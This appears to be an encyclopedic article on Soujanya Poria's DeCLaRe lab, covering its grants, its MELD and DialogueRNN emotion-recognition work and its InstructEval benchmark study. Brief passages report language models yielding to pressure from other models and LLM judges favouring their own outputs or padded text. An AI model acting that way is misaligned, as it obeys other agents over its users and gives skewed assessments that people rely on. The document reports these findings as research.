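# Soujanya Poria: from emotion recognition to language-model safety at the DeCLaRe lab

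## Career, posts and the DeCLaRe lab

Soujanya Poria is a computer scientist in Singapore who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Poria became known for research in affective computing (the study of systems that detect, interpret or express human emotion), especially for work on identifying what each speaker in a conversation feels. Since about 2023, Poria's group, the DeCLaRe lab, has also published on the safety of large language models: how to provoke harmful answers, restore safety training that a model has lost, and check whether a chatbot sticks to its assigned job.

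Much of the best-known work on AI safety comes from the companies that build the largest models and from organisations that do little else. The DeCLaRe lab, by contrast, is a university group that already had its own research subject and took up safety alongside several other interests. Poria's career therefore gives a fair picture of what such a group can contribute to safety and how much of its attention safety gets.

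### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. People use it to answer questions and carry out tasks. What it learns is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning changes the weights of an existing model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. This costs a small fraction of what training from scratch does, so a university lab can afford it. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of instructions paired with good responses. It turns a model that mostly continues whatever text it receives into one that tends to do what the user asked.

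Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The items and the rule limit what a score can show about a model.

In the lab's papers, safety alignment means training a model to avoid harmful output while staying helpful. The two aims conflict, since a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. This usage is narrower than elsewhere in the field, where "alignment" often refers to whether a very capable system would pursue the goals its developers intended. Red-teaming is testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully, so that developers can find and fix its weaknesses.

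### Education and posts

According to the academic record Poria keeps online, Poria studied computer science and engineering at Jadavpur University in Kolkata from August 2009 to December 2013, and two months later began a doctorate at the University of Stirling in Scotland that lasted until June 2017. Amir Hussain and David Cairns supervised the thesis. Stirling's repository lists eight papers with the thesis. Hussain co-authored all eight, and Erik Cambria, another sentiment analysis researcher, co-authored six.

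The thesis was about sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a piece of text or speech expresses a positive or a negative attitude. Poria (2017), in *Novel symbolic and machine-learning approaches for text-based and multimodal sentiment analysis*, used the grammar of a sentence to pick out concepts, which are units of meaning rather than single words. Poria then placed those concepts in EmoSenticSpace, a mathematical space arranged by their emotional associations. A set of linguistic rules, which Poria called "sentiment flow", worked alongside a neural network to judge the text. Finally, Poria added a visual component, which made the system multimodal, meaning that it used more than one kind of signal, in this case text and images of the speaker. Most work of this kind no longer uses hand-written linguistic rules, but Poria remained interested in combining signals for the next decade.

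After Stirling, Poria moved to Singapore. An early staff profile, SUTD's *Soujanya Poria*, lists posts as a scientist at the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A\*STAR), the country's public research agency, and at Temasek Laboratories, a research institute within Nanyang Technological University (NTU). In 2018 NTU awarded Poria its Presidential Postdoctoral Fellowship, with a US$150,000 research grant. The grant funded a project on dialogue systems that respond to a user's emotions.

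In 2019 Poria was setting up a lab at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), a post that lasted six years. SUTD awarded Poria a Provost's Chair Early Career Professorship in 2024, and by 2025 Poria was a tenured associate professor there. Poria returned to NTU that year. A National University of Singapore profile, *Soujanya Poria*, lists the current post as Associate Professor in NTU's School of Electrical and Electronic Engineering. An older homepage still lists the SUTD chair and a planned move to NTU "after this summer".

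### The lab

DeCLaRe stands for Deep Cognition and Language Research. According to the lab, Poria established it at SUTD in 2019 with three founding members: Navonil Majumder, Devamanyu Hazarika and Deepanway Ghosal. Poria advised all three as doctoral students. Majumder, who took a doctorate at the Instituto Politécnico Nacional in Mexico, thanks Poria in the thesis as one of two advisers. Poria was also one of two advisers for Hazarika's doctorate at the National University of Singapore. The lab thus formalised a group that already existed across several universities.

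DeCLaRe Lab's *Research* sets out four early lines of work, none of them on safety: multimodal interaction, commonsense reasoning, question answering, and emotion and empathy in dialogue. One topic was sarcasm, because a sarcastic remark often seems sincere until one hears the speaker's voice or sees their face. The commonsense work included questions such as whether an elephant can fit through a doorway. People answer this at once from what they know about sizes, but a model may get it wrong because people rarely write such comparisons down.

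The lab now lists six themes, with safety first:

- Safety covers red-teaming, the way models refuse requests, methods for changing a model's behaviour, and "operational safety", the lab's term for whether a model keeps to the purpose a deployer has given it.
- Trustworthiness is mostly about answers that rest on documents and cite them correctly.
- Multimodality takes in language, images, audio and video. The older work on emotion now sits here.
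- AI for Science uses language models to propose hypotheses, so far chiefly in chemistry.
- Efficiency means cheaper training and cheaper use of models.
- Embodied AI concerns robots, and in particular vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and put out movements.

Poria lists eleven current doctoral students and seven who have graduated. Of the graduates, Hazarika works at Amazon, Ghosal at Google DeepMind, Chia Yew Ken at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and Wei Han at Huawei, while Chen Hui stayed in academic research at NTU. Former junior members went to ByteDance, PayPal and A\*STAR, according to DeCLaRe Lab's *People*. Rishabh Bhardwaj, the most important alumnus for the safety work, was a doctoral student from 2020 to 2025, co-authored several of the lab's safety papers and founded the company Walled AI.

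### Where safety stands among the lab's interests

Listing a topic first on a web page takes no resources, so grants are a better guide to the lab's priorities. The table shows the largest current grants and the two most directly related to safety, with amounts as listed on Poria's own page.

| Project | Funder | Period | Poria's role | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-transformer language models | AI Singapore | 2025–2028 | Co-investigator | S$4.9M (total) |
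| Embodied foundation models | CNRS@CREATE and Singapore's National Research Foundation | 2026–2029 | Principal investigator | S$3.33M (of S$10M) |
| Vision-language-action models | KLASS | 2026–2028 | Principal investigator | S$1.5M |
| Preventing hallucination in LLMs | DSO National Laboratories | 2023–2026 | Principal investigator | S$800K |
| AI governance | AI Singapore | 2024–2026 | Principal investigator | S$500K |
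| Superalignment grant | OpenAI | not stated | Co-investigator | S$200K |

Some of these figures are approximate. DeCLaRe Lab's *Funded Projects* lists the OpenAI grant at S$238,237, with Poria as co-lead investigator, and the hallucination grant at S$600K instead of S$800K. It also includes a safety-related grant missing from Poria's list, S$245,700 from the Ministry of Education for Walled AI, from June 2024 to December 2025. With either set of figures, the governance, OpenAI and Walled AI grants total a little under S$1 million. The two robotics grants total S$4.83 million, about five times as much.

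That ratio probably overstates the difference in interest. Robots are expensive, while much safety research on language models needs only some computing time and a few students. Funders also have their own priorities. Still, the two largest new grants that Poria directs, which both began in January 2026, are for robotics, and the governance grant runs out at the end of the year.

The safety grants also differ in purpose. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, is funding trustworthy language models suited to governance questions specific to Singapore. The OpenAI grant had a much longer-term aim. It came from *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a US$10 million scheme that OpenAI ran in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt to fund technical research on keeping AI systems safe once they are more capable than people. Topics included interpretability (working out what happens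 inside a model), the use of AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems, and robustness against deliberate attack. Academic labs could receive between US$100,000 and US$2 million, and the award to Poria's team, about S$200,000, was near the bottom of that range. OpenAI wanted to draw newcomers in and required no earlier work on alignment, so the award is a sign of a promising proposal rather than of existing standing in the field.

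The publication record differs slightly from the funding. The dblp page *Soujanya Poria* lists 34 preprints from 2024. Seven of them deal with safety in a fairly strict sense: red-teaming methods, ways of restoring or steering safe behaviour, the side effects of editing a model, and tools for safety testing. Two are about robots or planning for them. The total for 2025 is 21, with four on robotics and only one, OffTopicEval, squarely on safety. A few others from 2025 are closely related to safety, including one on how language models give way to pressure from other models. One year's output from one group is a small sample, and preprints vary a great deal in importance. But 2024 looks like the high point of the safety work by volume so far, and the robotics grants give some reason to expect the shift towards robotics to last.

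### Awards

Poria's main prizes were for the earlier research. In 2022 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, named Poria one of its "10 to Watch" in AI. The IEEE Computer Society said the choice was for work on combining text, sound and images to recognise emotion and behaviour. Poria received Singapore's Young Scientist Award in 2023. The formal citation, in the President's Science and Technology Awards' *Young Scientist Award 2023* (2023), is for multimodal conversational AI and "outstanding work in affective computing". Safety appears only near the end of the supporting text, which lists "safety checking of LLMs" among current projects.

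MIT Technology Review also included Poria in its regional list of innovators under 35 that autumn. Its profile, *Soujanya Poria* (2023), cites MELD, a dataset of emotionally labelled conversations, along with commonsense reasoning and Tango, a model that turns a written description into sound, but does not mention safety. In the university's November 2023 announcement, however, Poria thanked the team for its work on "the safety, trustworthiness and ethical standards of Large Language Models" (SUTD, 2023).

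The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society gave Poria its early-career award for 2024, and the grounds were again deep-learning models for understanding conversation, sentiment and emotion, as SUTD's *IEEE CIS 2024 Outstanding Early Career Award* (2024) reports. Career prizes recognise many years of work, so they would be unlikely to reward safety research that had barely begun. They are good evidence of Poria's standing in affective computing, but they don't show whether the safety papers are good.

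A paper by Siqi Shen, Poria and others won the Social Impact Award at the 2024 meeting of NAACL, a leading conference on language processing. It examined how well language models handle everyday knowledge that varies across cultures.

### The 2023 Singapore Conference on AI

In December 2023 Poria took part in the Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good (SCAI), which had safety explicitly on its agenda. Singapore's government hosted the conference from 4 to 6 December in partnership with the Topos Institute, a research organisation. The organisers' participant page, SCAI's *Soujanya PORIA* (2023), describes Poria as an assistant professor of natural language processing with more than 20,000 citations, and its biography does not mention safety research. SCAI (2023) also lists Alondra Nelson, a social scientist at the Institute for Advanced Study, and Andrew Critch, an AI researcher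 at the University of California, Berkeley.

The meeting produced a list of twelve questions, which the organisers hoped would guide research and policy. They appear in full in the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023), which gives the number of delegates as 42. Most are about topics such as education, scientific discovery, data sharing and fair competition. Three are directly about safety. One is about how to draw out the values that AI systems should follow and build them in. Another is about reducing both catastrophic risks and harms already under way, with the caveat that experts disagree on how severe, likely, urgent and reversible these are. The third is the closest to the DeCLaRe lab's work: "How can we establish and uphold methodologies for AI safety evaluation?"

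The delegates wrote as a group over three days. For each question they listed their assumptions, some possible approaches, the known difficulties and ways to recognise progress. According to the foreword of SCAI (2023), the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual participant, so no passage, including the one on catastrophic risk, can be read as a statement of Poria's own views.

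## Emotion recognition in conversation: MELD and DialogueRNN

Poria worked on product reviews before doing the emotion research that won several prizes. A review may praise a phone's screen and complain about its battery, so a program has to find what each opinion is about. Researchers call these targets aspects, and the task aspect extraction. In *Aspect extraction for opinion mining with a deep convolutional neural network*, Poria, Cambria and Gelbukh (2016) used a convolutional network, which slides small filters along its input to pick up local patterns. The network looked at each word along with the two on each side and predicted whether the word was part of an aspect. A few hand-written grammar rules caught some aspects that the network missed. The measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a system finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. On laptop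 reviews the combination scored 82.3, against 74.6 for the best earlier system, and on restaurant reviews 87.2 against 84.0. The rules added only about a point, while learning word meanings from Amazon reviews instead of news stories added 3.4 points on the laptop reviews.

People also show their opinions in their faces and voices. Poria, Cambria and Gelbukh (2015), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Textual Features and Multiple Kernel Learning*, sorted 447 short video clips, each of one person speaking one sentence, into positive and negative. They compared two ways of combining words, face and voice. Feature-level fusion joins the measurements of all three into one list and gives it to a single classifier. Decision-level fusion trains a separate classifier for each and then combines their outputs. Accuracy was 79.8% with words alone, 76.4% with the face and 74.2% with the voice. Feature-level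 fusion of all three reached 88.6%, and decision-level fusion reached at most 82.1%. The test was small, and Poria's later work on conversation found much smaller gains from adding sound and video.

### Why conversation is harder

Unlike most reviews, an utterance (one speaker's stretch of speech or text in a conversation) often doesn't make sense on its own. *Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "Yeah", which can express pleasure or annoyance depending on the lines before it. The emotion also depends on the speaker's situation. Someone who replies "This is great!" to news of a cancelled order is sincere if they couldn't afford the order, and probably sarcastic if they wanted it.

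Emotions also tend to persist from one turn to the next, which psychologists call emotional inertia, until another person says something that changes them. A program can therefore do fairly well by assuming that a speaker's emotion stays the same, but it will miss the most important moments, when the emotion changes.

In 2018 the leading system was the conversational memory network (CMN), which Poria had also helped develop. It kept a separate memory for each of two speakers, but it did not use the speaker's identity when classifying an utterance and could not easily handle more than two speakers.

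### MELD

Earlier datasets of emotional conversation with sound and video had only two speakers at a time. Poria, Hazarika and colleagues (2018) built *MELD* from the television series *Friends*, with larger groups and nearly twice as many utterances. They started from EmotionLines, a set of *Friends* transcripts that other researchers had labelled, and used subtitle timings to match each line with its video clip. MELD contains 1,433 dialogues and 13,708 utterances. Dialogues average fewer than ten utterances, and utterances average eight words.

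Three graduate students watched the clips and gave each utterance one of seven labels: anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutral, sadness or surprise. The team used the majority label. If all three students disagreed, the team dropped the utterance and the dialogue containing it. One such utterance was "I was surprised to see a kangaroo in a World War epic", which one student labeled surprise, another anger and the third joy.

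Poria and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. MELD's kappa is 0.43, which is modest but higher than the 0.34 for EmotionLines, whose annotators had only the text. The team credits the video for the improvement, and it clearly helped in some cases. For example, "This guy fell asleep!" had only the vague label "non-neutral" in EmotionLines, but the speaker's face and voice show that he is angry. However, EmotionLines also used different annotators, who were online crowd workers, so the video may not explain the whole rise.

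The labels are also very uneven. Neutral accounts for 6,436 utterances, or 47%. Joy has 2,308, surprise 1,636, anger 1,607 and sadness 1,002, while disgust has 361 and fear 358. The test set contains just 50 fearful utterances, and a program that always answered "neutral" would be right on 48% of it. The method of averaging the seven emotions' F1 scores therefore matters. Weighted F1 counts each emotion in proportion to its frequency, so neutral dominates, while macro F1 counts all seven equally.

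### How DialogueRNN works

Navonil Majumder, later a founding member of the lab, was the lead author of *DialogueRNN* (2018), whose model became the standard point of comparison. Majumder, Poria and colleagues assumed that an utterance's emotion depends on the speaker, the preceding conversation and the emotions already expressed, and gave each its own recurrent unit.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a state, a list of numbers that summarises what has come so far. DialogueRNN uses gated recurrent units (GRUs), which learn how much of the old state to overwrite. In the equations below, $u_t$ is the list of numbers that represents utterance $t$, $q_{s,t}$ is the state of the person speaking at that point, and $\oplus$ joins two lists end to end.

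The global state $g_t$ follows the whole conversation. Its update combines the new utterance with the speaker's previous state:

$$g_t = \mathrm{GRU}_G(g_{t-1},\ u_t \oplus q_{s,t-1})$$

The model then needs to know which earlier parts of the conversation bear on the new utterance. It uses attention, a way of taking a weighted average in which the model itself computes the weights:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(u_t^{\top} W_\alpha [g_1, \dots, g_{t-1}]), \qquad c_t = \sum_{i<t} \alpha_i\, g_i$$

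The matrix $W_\alpha$, which training adjusts, gives each earlier global state a relevance score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The result, $c_t$, is the context for this utterance, and it goes into the speaker's new state:

$$q_{s,t} = \mathrm{GRU}_P(q_{s,t-1},\ u_t \oplus c_t)$$

Everyone else's state stays as it was. Finally, the emotion representation $e_t$ combines the speaker's new state with the emotion representation of the previous utterance, whoever spoke it:

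$$e_t = \mathrm{GRU}_E(e_{t-1},\ q_{s,t})$$

A small network converts $e_t$ into a probability for each label, and the model outputs the most likely one.

Take a short exchange. Ana says "The order has been cancelled." Ben answers "This is great!" Ana says "Yeah." All states start as zeros.

1. Ana's first utterance has no earlier global states to average. The paper's main text gives no rule for this case, so assume that $c_1$ is zero too. Ana's state becomes $q_{A,1}$, which depends only on her words, and $e_1$ follows from it. The global state becomes $g_1$. Ben's state is still zero.
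2. For Ben's reply there is one earlier global state, so it gets all the weight and $c_2 = g_1$. Ben's new state combines "This is great!" with the news of the cancellation. The emotion representation $e_2$ combines that state with $e_1$. Ana's state does not change.
3. For Ana's "Yeah" there are two earlier global states. If their relevance scores are 1 and 2, softmax gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73, so $c_3 = 0.27g_1 + 0.73g_2$, and Ben's remark counts for more. Ana's new state combines this context with "Yeah" and with $q_{A,1}$, her state from two turns ago. The label then comes from $e_3$, which also draws on $e_2$.

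A classifier could infer almost nothing from "Yeah" alone. Here the model also has what Ana said before, what Ben said, and an estimate of Ben's emotion. The equations only make this information available. The model has to learn from labelled examples how to use it, and it may still miss any sarcasm in what Ben said.

### First results

Majumder and colleagues tested the model on two older datasets. IEMOCAP contains filmed conversations between pairs of actors, with six labels that include frustration and excitement. AVEC contains conversations between people and artificial agents, rated on four numerical scales, such as how positive or how intense an emotion is.

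Using only the text of IEMOCAP, the basic DialogueRNN scored a weighted F1 of 59.9, against 56.1 for CMN. The best variant reached 62.8, a gain of 6.6 points over CMN, but it processes the conversation in both directions, using later utterances to label earlier ones. This works for analysing recordings but not for a chatbot that has to reply immediately, so the basic model's gain of 3.8 points is the fairer figure for live use. The basic model also outperformed CMN on all four AVEC scales.

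The team then removed parts of the model to find out what each contributed. Without the speaker states, the IEMOCAP score fell from 59.9 to 55.6, slightly below CMN. Without the emotion unit, it fell to 57.4. These results are good evidence that tracking speakers produced much of the gain, at least on this dataset. Updating the listeners' states from their facial expressions made the score slightly worse. Adding sound and video to the best variant raised its score by only 0.2 points.

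The model was still less accurate when a speaker's emotion had changed since their previous turn, classifying 47.5% of these utterances correctly, compared with 69.2% when the emotion had stayed the same.

### Scores on MELD from 2018 to 2026

DialogueRNN reached a weighted F1 of 60.3 on MELD with text and audio. bcLSTM, an older network that ignores who is speaking, scored 59.3, and a text classifier with no context scored 55.0. None of these baselines used the video, because finding the speaker's face in a scene with several people was too hard. DialogueRNN scored 77.4 on neutral utterances, 11.7 on fear and 7.9 on disgust. The unweighted average of its seven scores, the macro F1, is about 40.

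Speaker tracking helped much less on MELD than on IEMOCAP. With text alone, DialogueRNN beat bcLSTM by 0.6 points on MELD and by about 5 on IEMOCAP, even in its basic form. This is probably because IEMOCAP conversations are longer, averaging 49 utterances. *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2026) supports this explanation, since it found that giving a newer text model more of the preceding conversation stopped helping almost immediately on MELD.

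The 2018 scores are now out of date, although papers such as *Do LLMs Feel?* (2025) still use DialogueRNN as a baseline. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *From Generative to Discriminative*, list two stronger systems from 2025: LaERC-S, which gives an LLM information about the speakers, and DialogueMMT, which uses text and video. *CLEAR* (2026) reports a similar result, with a much higher macro F1 than DialogueRNN's. Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, tested general-purpose LLMs with no training on the task.

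| System | Year | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialogueRNN, text and audio | 2018 | 60.3 | 40 (calculated from class scores) | Poria and colleagues |
| LaERC-S | 2025 | 69.3 | not listed | Watawana and colleagues |
| DialogueMMT | 2025 | 70.7 | not listed | Watawana and colleagues |
| CLEAR | 2026 | 70.1 | 57.5 | *CLEAR* |
| LLaMA-70B, no training on the task | 2026 | 62.8 | 52.0 | Ben Khalifa and colleagues |

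An LLM not trained for this task thus did slightly better than DialogueRNN on weighted F1 and far better on the rarer emotions, but was still well behind the specialised systems. *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) found the same ordering, though its best LLM, Llama 4 Scout, had a macro F1 of only 44.6. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the results are weak evidence of what the strongest LLMs could do.

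Rare emotions remain a weakness even for specialised systems. *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports an F1 of 81.3 for neutral and 30.6 for fear.

Most of these scores also depend on accurate transcripts. Watawana and colleagues found that many MELD clips don't line up with their text, and some cut off most of the line. Their speech recogniser got about a third of the words wrong. Their best system had a weighted F1 of 64.8 with correct transcripts and 53.5 with the recogniser's output. Some of that loss comes from faults in MELD itself, but a real product would not have a perfect transcript either.

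### What the labels record

A weighted F1 of 70 on MELD measures agreement with the majority vote of three graduate students. The main objection to MELD is that such labels record what onlookers perceive, which may not be what the speaker feels. The problem is worse in a sitcom, because the actors perform emotions that a scriptwriter chose and may not feel any of them.

Poria and co-authors have conceded much of this. In a 2019 survey, Poria and colleagues acknowledged that a label depends on the annotator's perspective and called self-assessment by the speakers "arguably the best way" to label utterances. They explained that datasets don't use this method because stopping to report one's feelings would disrupt the conversation, and no one had yet tried asking people afterwards. In *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), Poria, Hazarika and colleagues wrote that MELD and similar datasets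 were too small and that their annotators did not agree well enough, which held back complex models. They added that, in their experience, simply joining the signals together worked about as well as most of the elaborate fusion methods.

Newer evidence suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Ben Khalifa and colleagues had four people relabel 200 utterances from each of four datasets, including MELD, and counted the original label as a fifth opinion. At least four of the five agreed in only 35% of cases, mostly on neutral utterances. When they accepted any label that a human had chosen, eight LLMs scored between 79% and 93% on MELD. This test is generous, because an utterance with several accepted labels is easy to get right. Still, some "errors" on MELD are answers that a reasonable person might give, so a difference of about a point between two systems deserves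 little weight.

More annotators would make the labels a more reliable record of how listeners perceive emotion, but not of what speakers feel. Perception is enough for many purposes. A customer-service chatbot, for example, mostly needs to notice what a human listener would, such as that the customer sounds angry. But the 2019 survey also suggested uses in legal trials and psychological analysis, where the difference between seeming upset and being upset can matter a great deal. A high score on dialogue from *Friends* is no evidence that a system can tell the two apart.

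## Instruction tuning and evaluation of language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but kept its weights and training data private. Researchers who wanted a chatbot they could study and modify soon began fine-tuning open foundation models, which have only learned to predict text, on answers that ChatGPT or a similar model had written. One of the best-known results was Vicuna, which a team from several universities built on Meta's foundation model LLaMA. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), training the 13-billion-parameter version on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations cost around $300, and the result had more than "90%*" of ChatGPT's quality.

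The asterisk led to a footnote describing the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". The team had used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write 80 questions and score the answers out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. But LLaMA, which had no instruction tuning, scored 513 in its own comparison with Vicuna, so a high percentage on this scale was not hard to get.

Chia Yew Ken, then one of Poria's doctoral students, led the lab's response. In *INSTRUCTEVAL*, Chia, Hong and colleagues (2023) wrote that claims like "90% ChatGPT Quality", without rigorous evaluation, "do not mean much" and might mislead the public into thinking highly capable models are easy to reproduce.

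### How InstructEval works

InstructEval has three parts:

- **Problem-solving.** This part uses five existing benchmarks. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks with complicated instructions. DROP requires arithmetic on facts from a passage, CRASS asks what would have happened if events had gone differently, and HumanEval consists of 164 short programming problems.
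- **Writing.** The team wrote 200 prompts, divided equally between informative, professional, argumentative and creative writing. ChatGPT scored each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and again for coherence.
- **Human values.** The HHH benchmark, which other researchers published in 2021, has 221 conversations with two possible replies each. The model has to choose the more helpful, honest or harmless one. Guessing scores 50%.

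A tuned model may do well because of its tuning or because its foundation model was already good. To separate the two, Chia and colleagues gave the foundation models the same tests and subtracted:

$$\Delta = \text{score of tuned model} - \text{score of its foundation model}$$

The table shows some of the problem-solving averages. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters (B). The foundation scores can be calculated from the other two columns.

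| Tuned model | Instruction data | Foundation | Tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 11B | Flan collection, 15M human-annotated examples | 21.3 | 50.8 | +29.5 |
| OPT-IML 30B | OPT-IML Bench | 22.2 | 38.7 | +16.5 |
| Alpaca-Lora 30B | 52K examples from GPT-3 | 45.0 | 48.6 | +3.6 |
| Alpaca-Lora 7B | 52K examples from GPT-3 | 27.6 | 31.1 | +3.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 70K ChatGPT conversations | 38.2 | 39.2 | +1.0 |
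| Dolly V2 12B | 15K human-annotated examples | 23.9 | 23.2 | −0.7 |

Vicuna's foundation model scored 17 points higher than Flan-T5's, but Vicuna itself scored almost 12 points lower than Flan-T5. ChatGPT averaged 64.5, so Vicuna had about 61% of ChatGPT's score on these tests, not 92%. Flan-T5 had a higher average than Vicuna despite scoring zero on programming, where Vicuna solved 15.2% of the problems. On the other four benchmarks, Flan-T5 averaged 63.5 and Vicuna 45.2.

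Some of Flan-T5's gain was probably easy to get. The untuned T5 scored 25.2 on MMLU, about the score expected from guessing on questions with four options. A score that low can mean a model lacks the knowledge, or only that it doesn't treat the prompt as a question to answer. Instruction tuning can fix the second problem without adding much knowledge.

### Does the instruction data matter most?

Chia and colleagues concluded that the quality of the instruction data had the greatest effect on performance. Comparing Flan-T5 with Vicuna alone can't establish this, because the two models also differ in foundation model and architecture, and Flan-T5's instruction data has about 200 times as many examples as Vicuna's.

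Comparisons that hold one factor fixed give more mixed results. The two Alpaca-Lora models were trained on the same data and improved by almost the same amount, but the larger one scored 17.5 points higher, nearly all because of its stronger foundation model. OpenAssistant used the same 30B LLaMA as the larger Alpaca-Lora but was trained on human-written conversations. It averaged 46.5, slightly less than Alpaca-Lora with its synthetic data. However, a 3B version of Flan-T5 reached 47.4, so with the Flan data a much smaller model lost little performance.

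Chia and colleagues suggested that noise in synthetic data might explain why Dolly V2 failed to improve, but they list Dolly's data as human-annotated.

A month earlier, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had varied the data and the foundation model separately in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But adding more ChatGPT conversations didn't improve scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and sometimes lowered them, while using larger foundation models raised them steadily. The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should concentrate on better foundation models.

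Both papers conclude that broad imitation of ChatGPT adds little problem-solving ability, but they recommend different alternatives, and neither settles which is better. Gudibande and colleagues did not test a collection like Flan, but they found that 6,000 synthetic examples of one kind of factual question greatly improved accuracy on that kind. This suggests that data made of well-defined tasks can raise scores a lot on similar tasks, especially when the foundation model starts low, which is a narrower claim than InstructEval's. The results don't show that data matters more than the foundation model.

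Retraining Vicuna itself on Flan data would be a fairer test because the underlying model would stay the same. DeCLaRe Lab took this approach in *Flacuna: Unleashing the Problem Solving Power of Vicuna using FLAN Fine-Tuning*, which it lists as a 2023 paper by Ghosal, Chia, Majumder and Poria. InstructEval's writing results give a reason to expect a drawback from such retraining.

### Writing and human values

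Flan-T5 came last of the five models in the writing test, averaging 2.58 for relevance and 3.15 for coherence, compared with 3.78 and 3.93 for ChatGPT. When asked to assess the view that ethical concerns should not constrain science, Flan-T5 wrote two sentences about the state's duty to protect the public. Flan-Alpaca, a T5-based model whose tuning included synthetic instructions from GPT-3, scored 3.51 and 3.46, although its problem-solving average was 5.5 points lower than Flan-T5's. The synthetic data therefore seems to have helped with writing, though it helped little with exams.

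The writing results probably contain a copying error. Dolly V2 and StableVicuna, a version of Vicuna further trained on human feedback, have identical scores in seven of the eight columns, and two different models are unlikely to match this closely by chance. Vicuna itself is not among the five models.

On the HHH benchmark, ChatGPT scored 86.6, Flan-Alpaca 79.1, Flan-T5 76.7 and Vicuna 65.9. Vicuna is built on LLaMA, which scored 61.8 before tuning, so it gained about four points. Alpaca, also built on LLaMA, fell to 49.5, no better than guessing. The benchmark has only 221 items, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but the gap between Flan-T5 and Vicuna is too large to be chance.

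The paper's discussion of these results also says incorrectly that Vicuna improved in honesty but not helpfulness. Its table shows honesty falling by 1.9 points and helpfulness rising by 9.1.

The bigger limitation is that the HHH benchmark tests whether a model can recognize the better response. In one item, a user asks the assistant to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter, and the model only has to pick the refusal over the cheerful acceptance. A model might choose correctly and still write something harmful in its own reply. The lab's later safety work, which includes a safety-tuned Vicuna called Starling, also tests what models write.

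### Using one model to judge another

InstructEval criticised informal evaluation but relied on ChatGPT to score the models' writing. Chia and colleagues had practical reasons, since human judges are expensive and often inconsistent. But ChatGPT was also one of the models it scored, and its answers received the top ranking.

The same month, members of the Vicuna team studied such judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT, was a much weaker judge. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, it gave a consistent verdict in only 46.2% of cases. They also padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words, and GPT-3.5 preferred the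 padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

InstructEval scored answers one at a time, which removed any effect of order, but padding an answer could still affect its score. Zheng and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-3.5 favoured its own answers, though they had too little data to be sure. They also warned that absolute scores may shift when the judge model changes. Flan-T5's low relevance score is probably real, since the gap is large and its answers clearly lacked substance, but a difference of a tenth of a point means little.

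Newer judges have some of the same faults. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models and found that order had almost no effect. But four of the five strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, and they chose it much more often than two human annotators did. The best setup matched human verdicts 71% of the time, with ties counted as a separate verdict. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges of combined text and images still tend to score their own outputs higher.

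There is also some evidence against scoring answers individually. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether judges could predict a model's ability on hard tasks from its correct solutions to easy ones. Comparing solutions in pairs cut the prediction error to about a fifth of the baseline's, while scoring them one at a time was not significantly better than the baseline. Predicting ability differs from rating an essay, so the result bears on InstructEval only indirectly.

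### The benchmarks by 2026

In 2023, the best open model in InstructEval's main table scored 58.4 on MMLU, and GPT-4 scored 86.4. Several leading models have since passed 90, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report an MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. They give HumanEval as an example of a saturated benchmark and BIG-Bench Hard as one that has held up. Larger tests generally took longer to saturate, and HumanEval is small. Other parts of InstructEval left little room for improvement from the start. The open model Flan-UL2 already scored 94.2 on CRASS in 2023.

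### Trust-Score and Trust-Align

The lab's next major work on evaluation dealt with models that answer from documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages related to a question, and the language model writes an answer from them, usually with citations. This should reduce hallucination, the production of false but convincing statements. But the model may ignore the passages and answer from what it learned in training, or answer when the passages don't contain the information needed.

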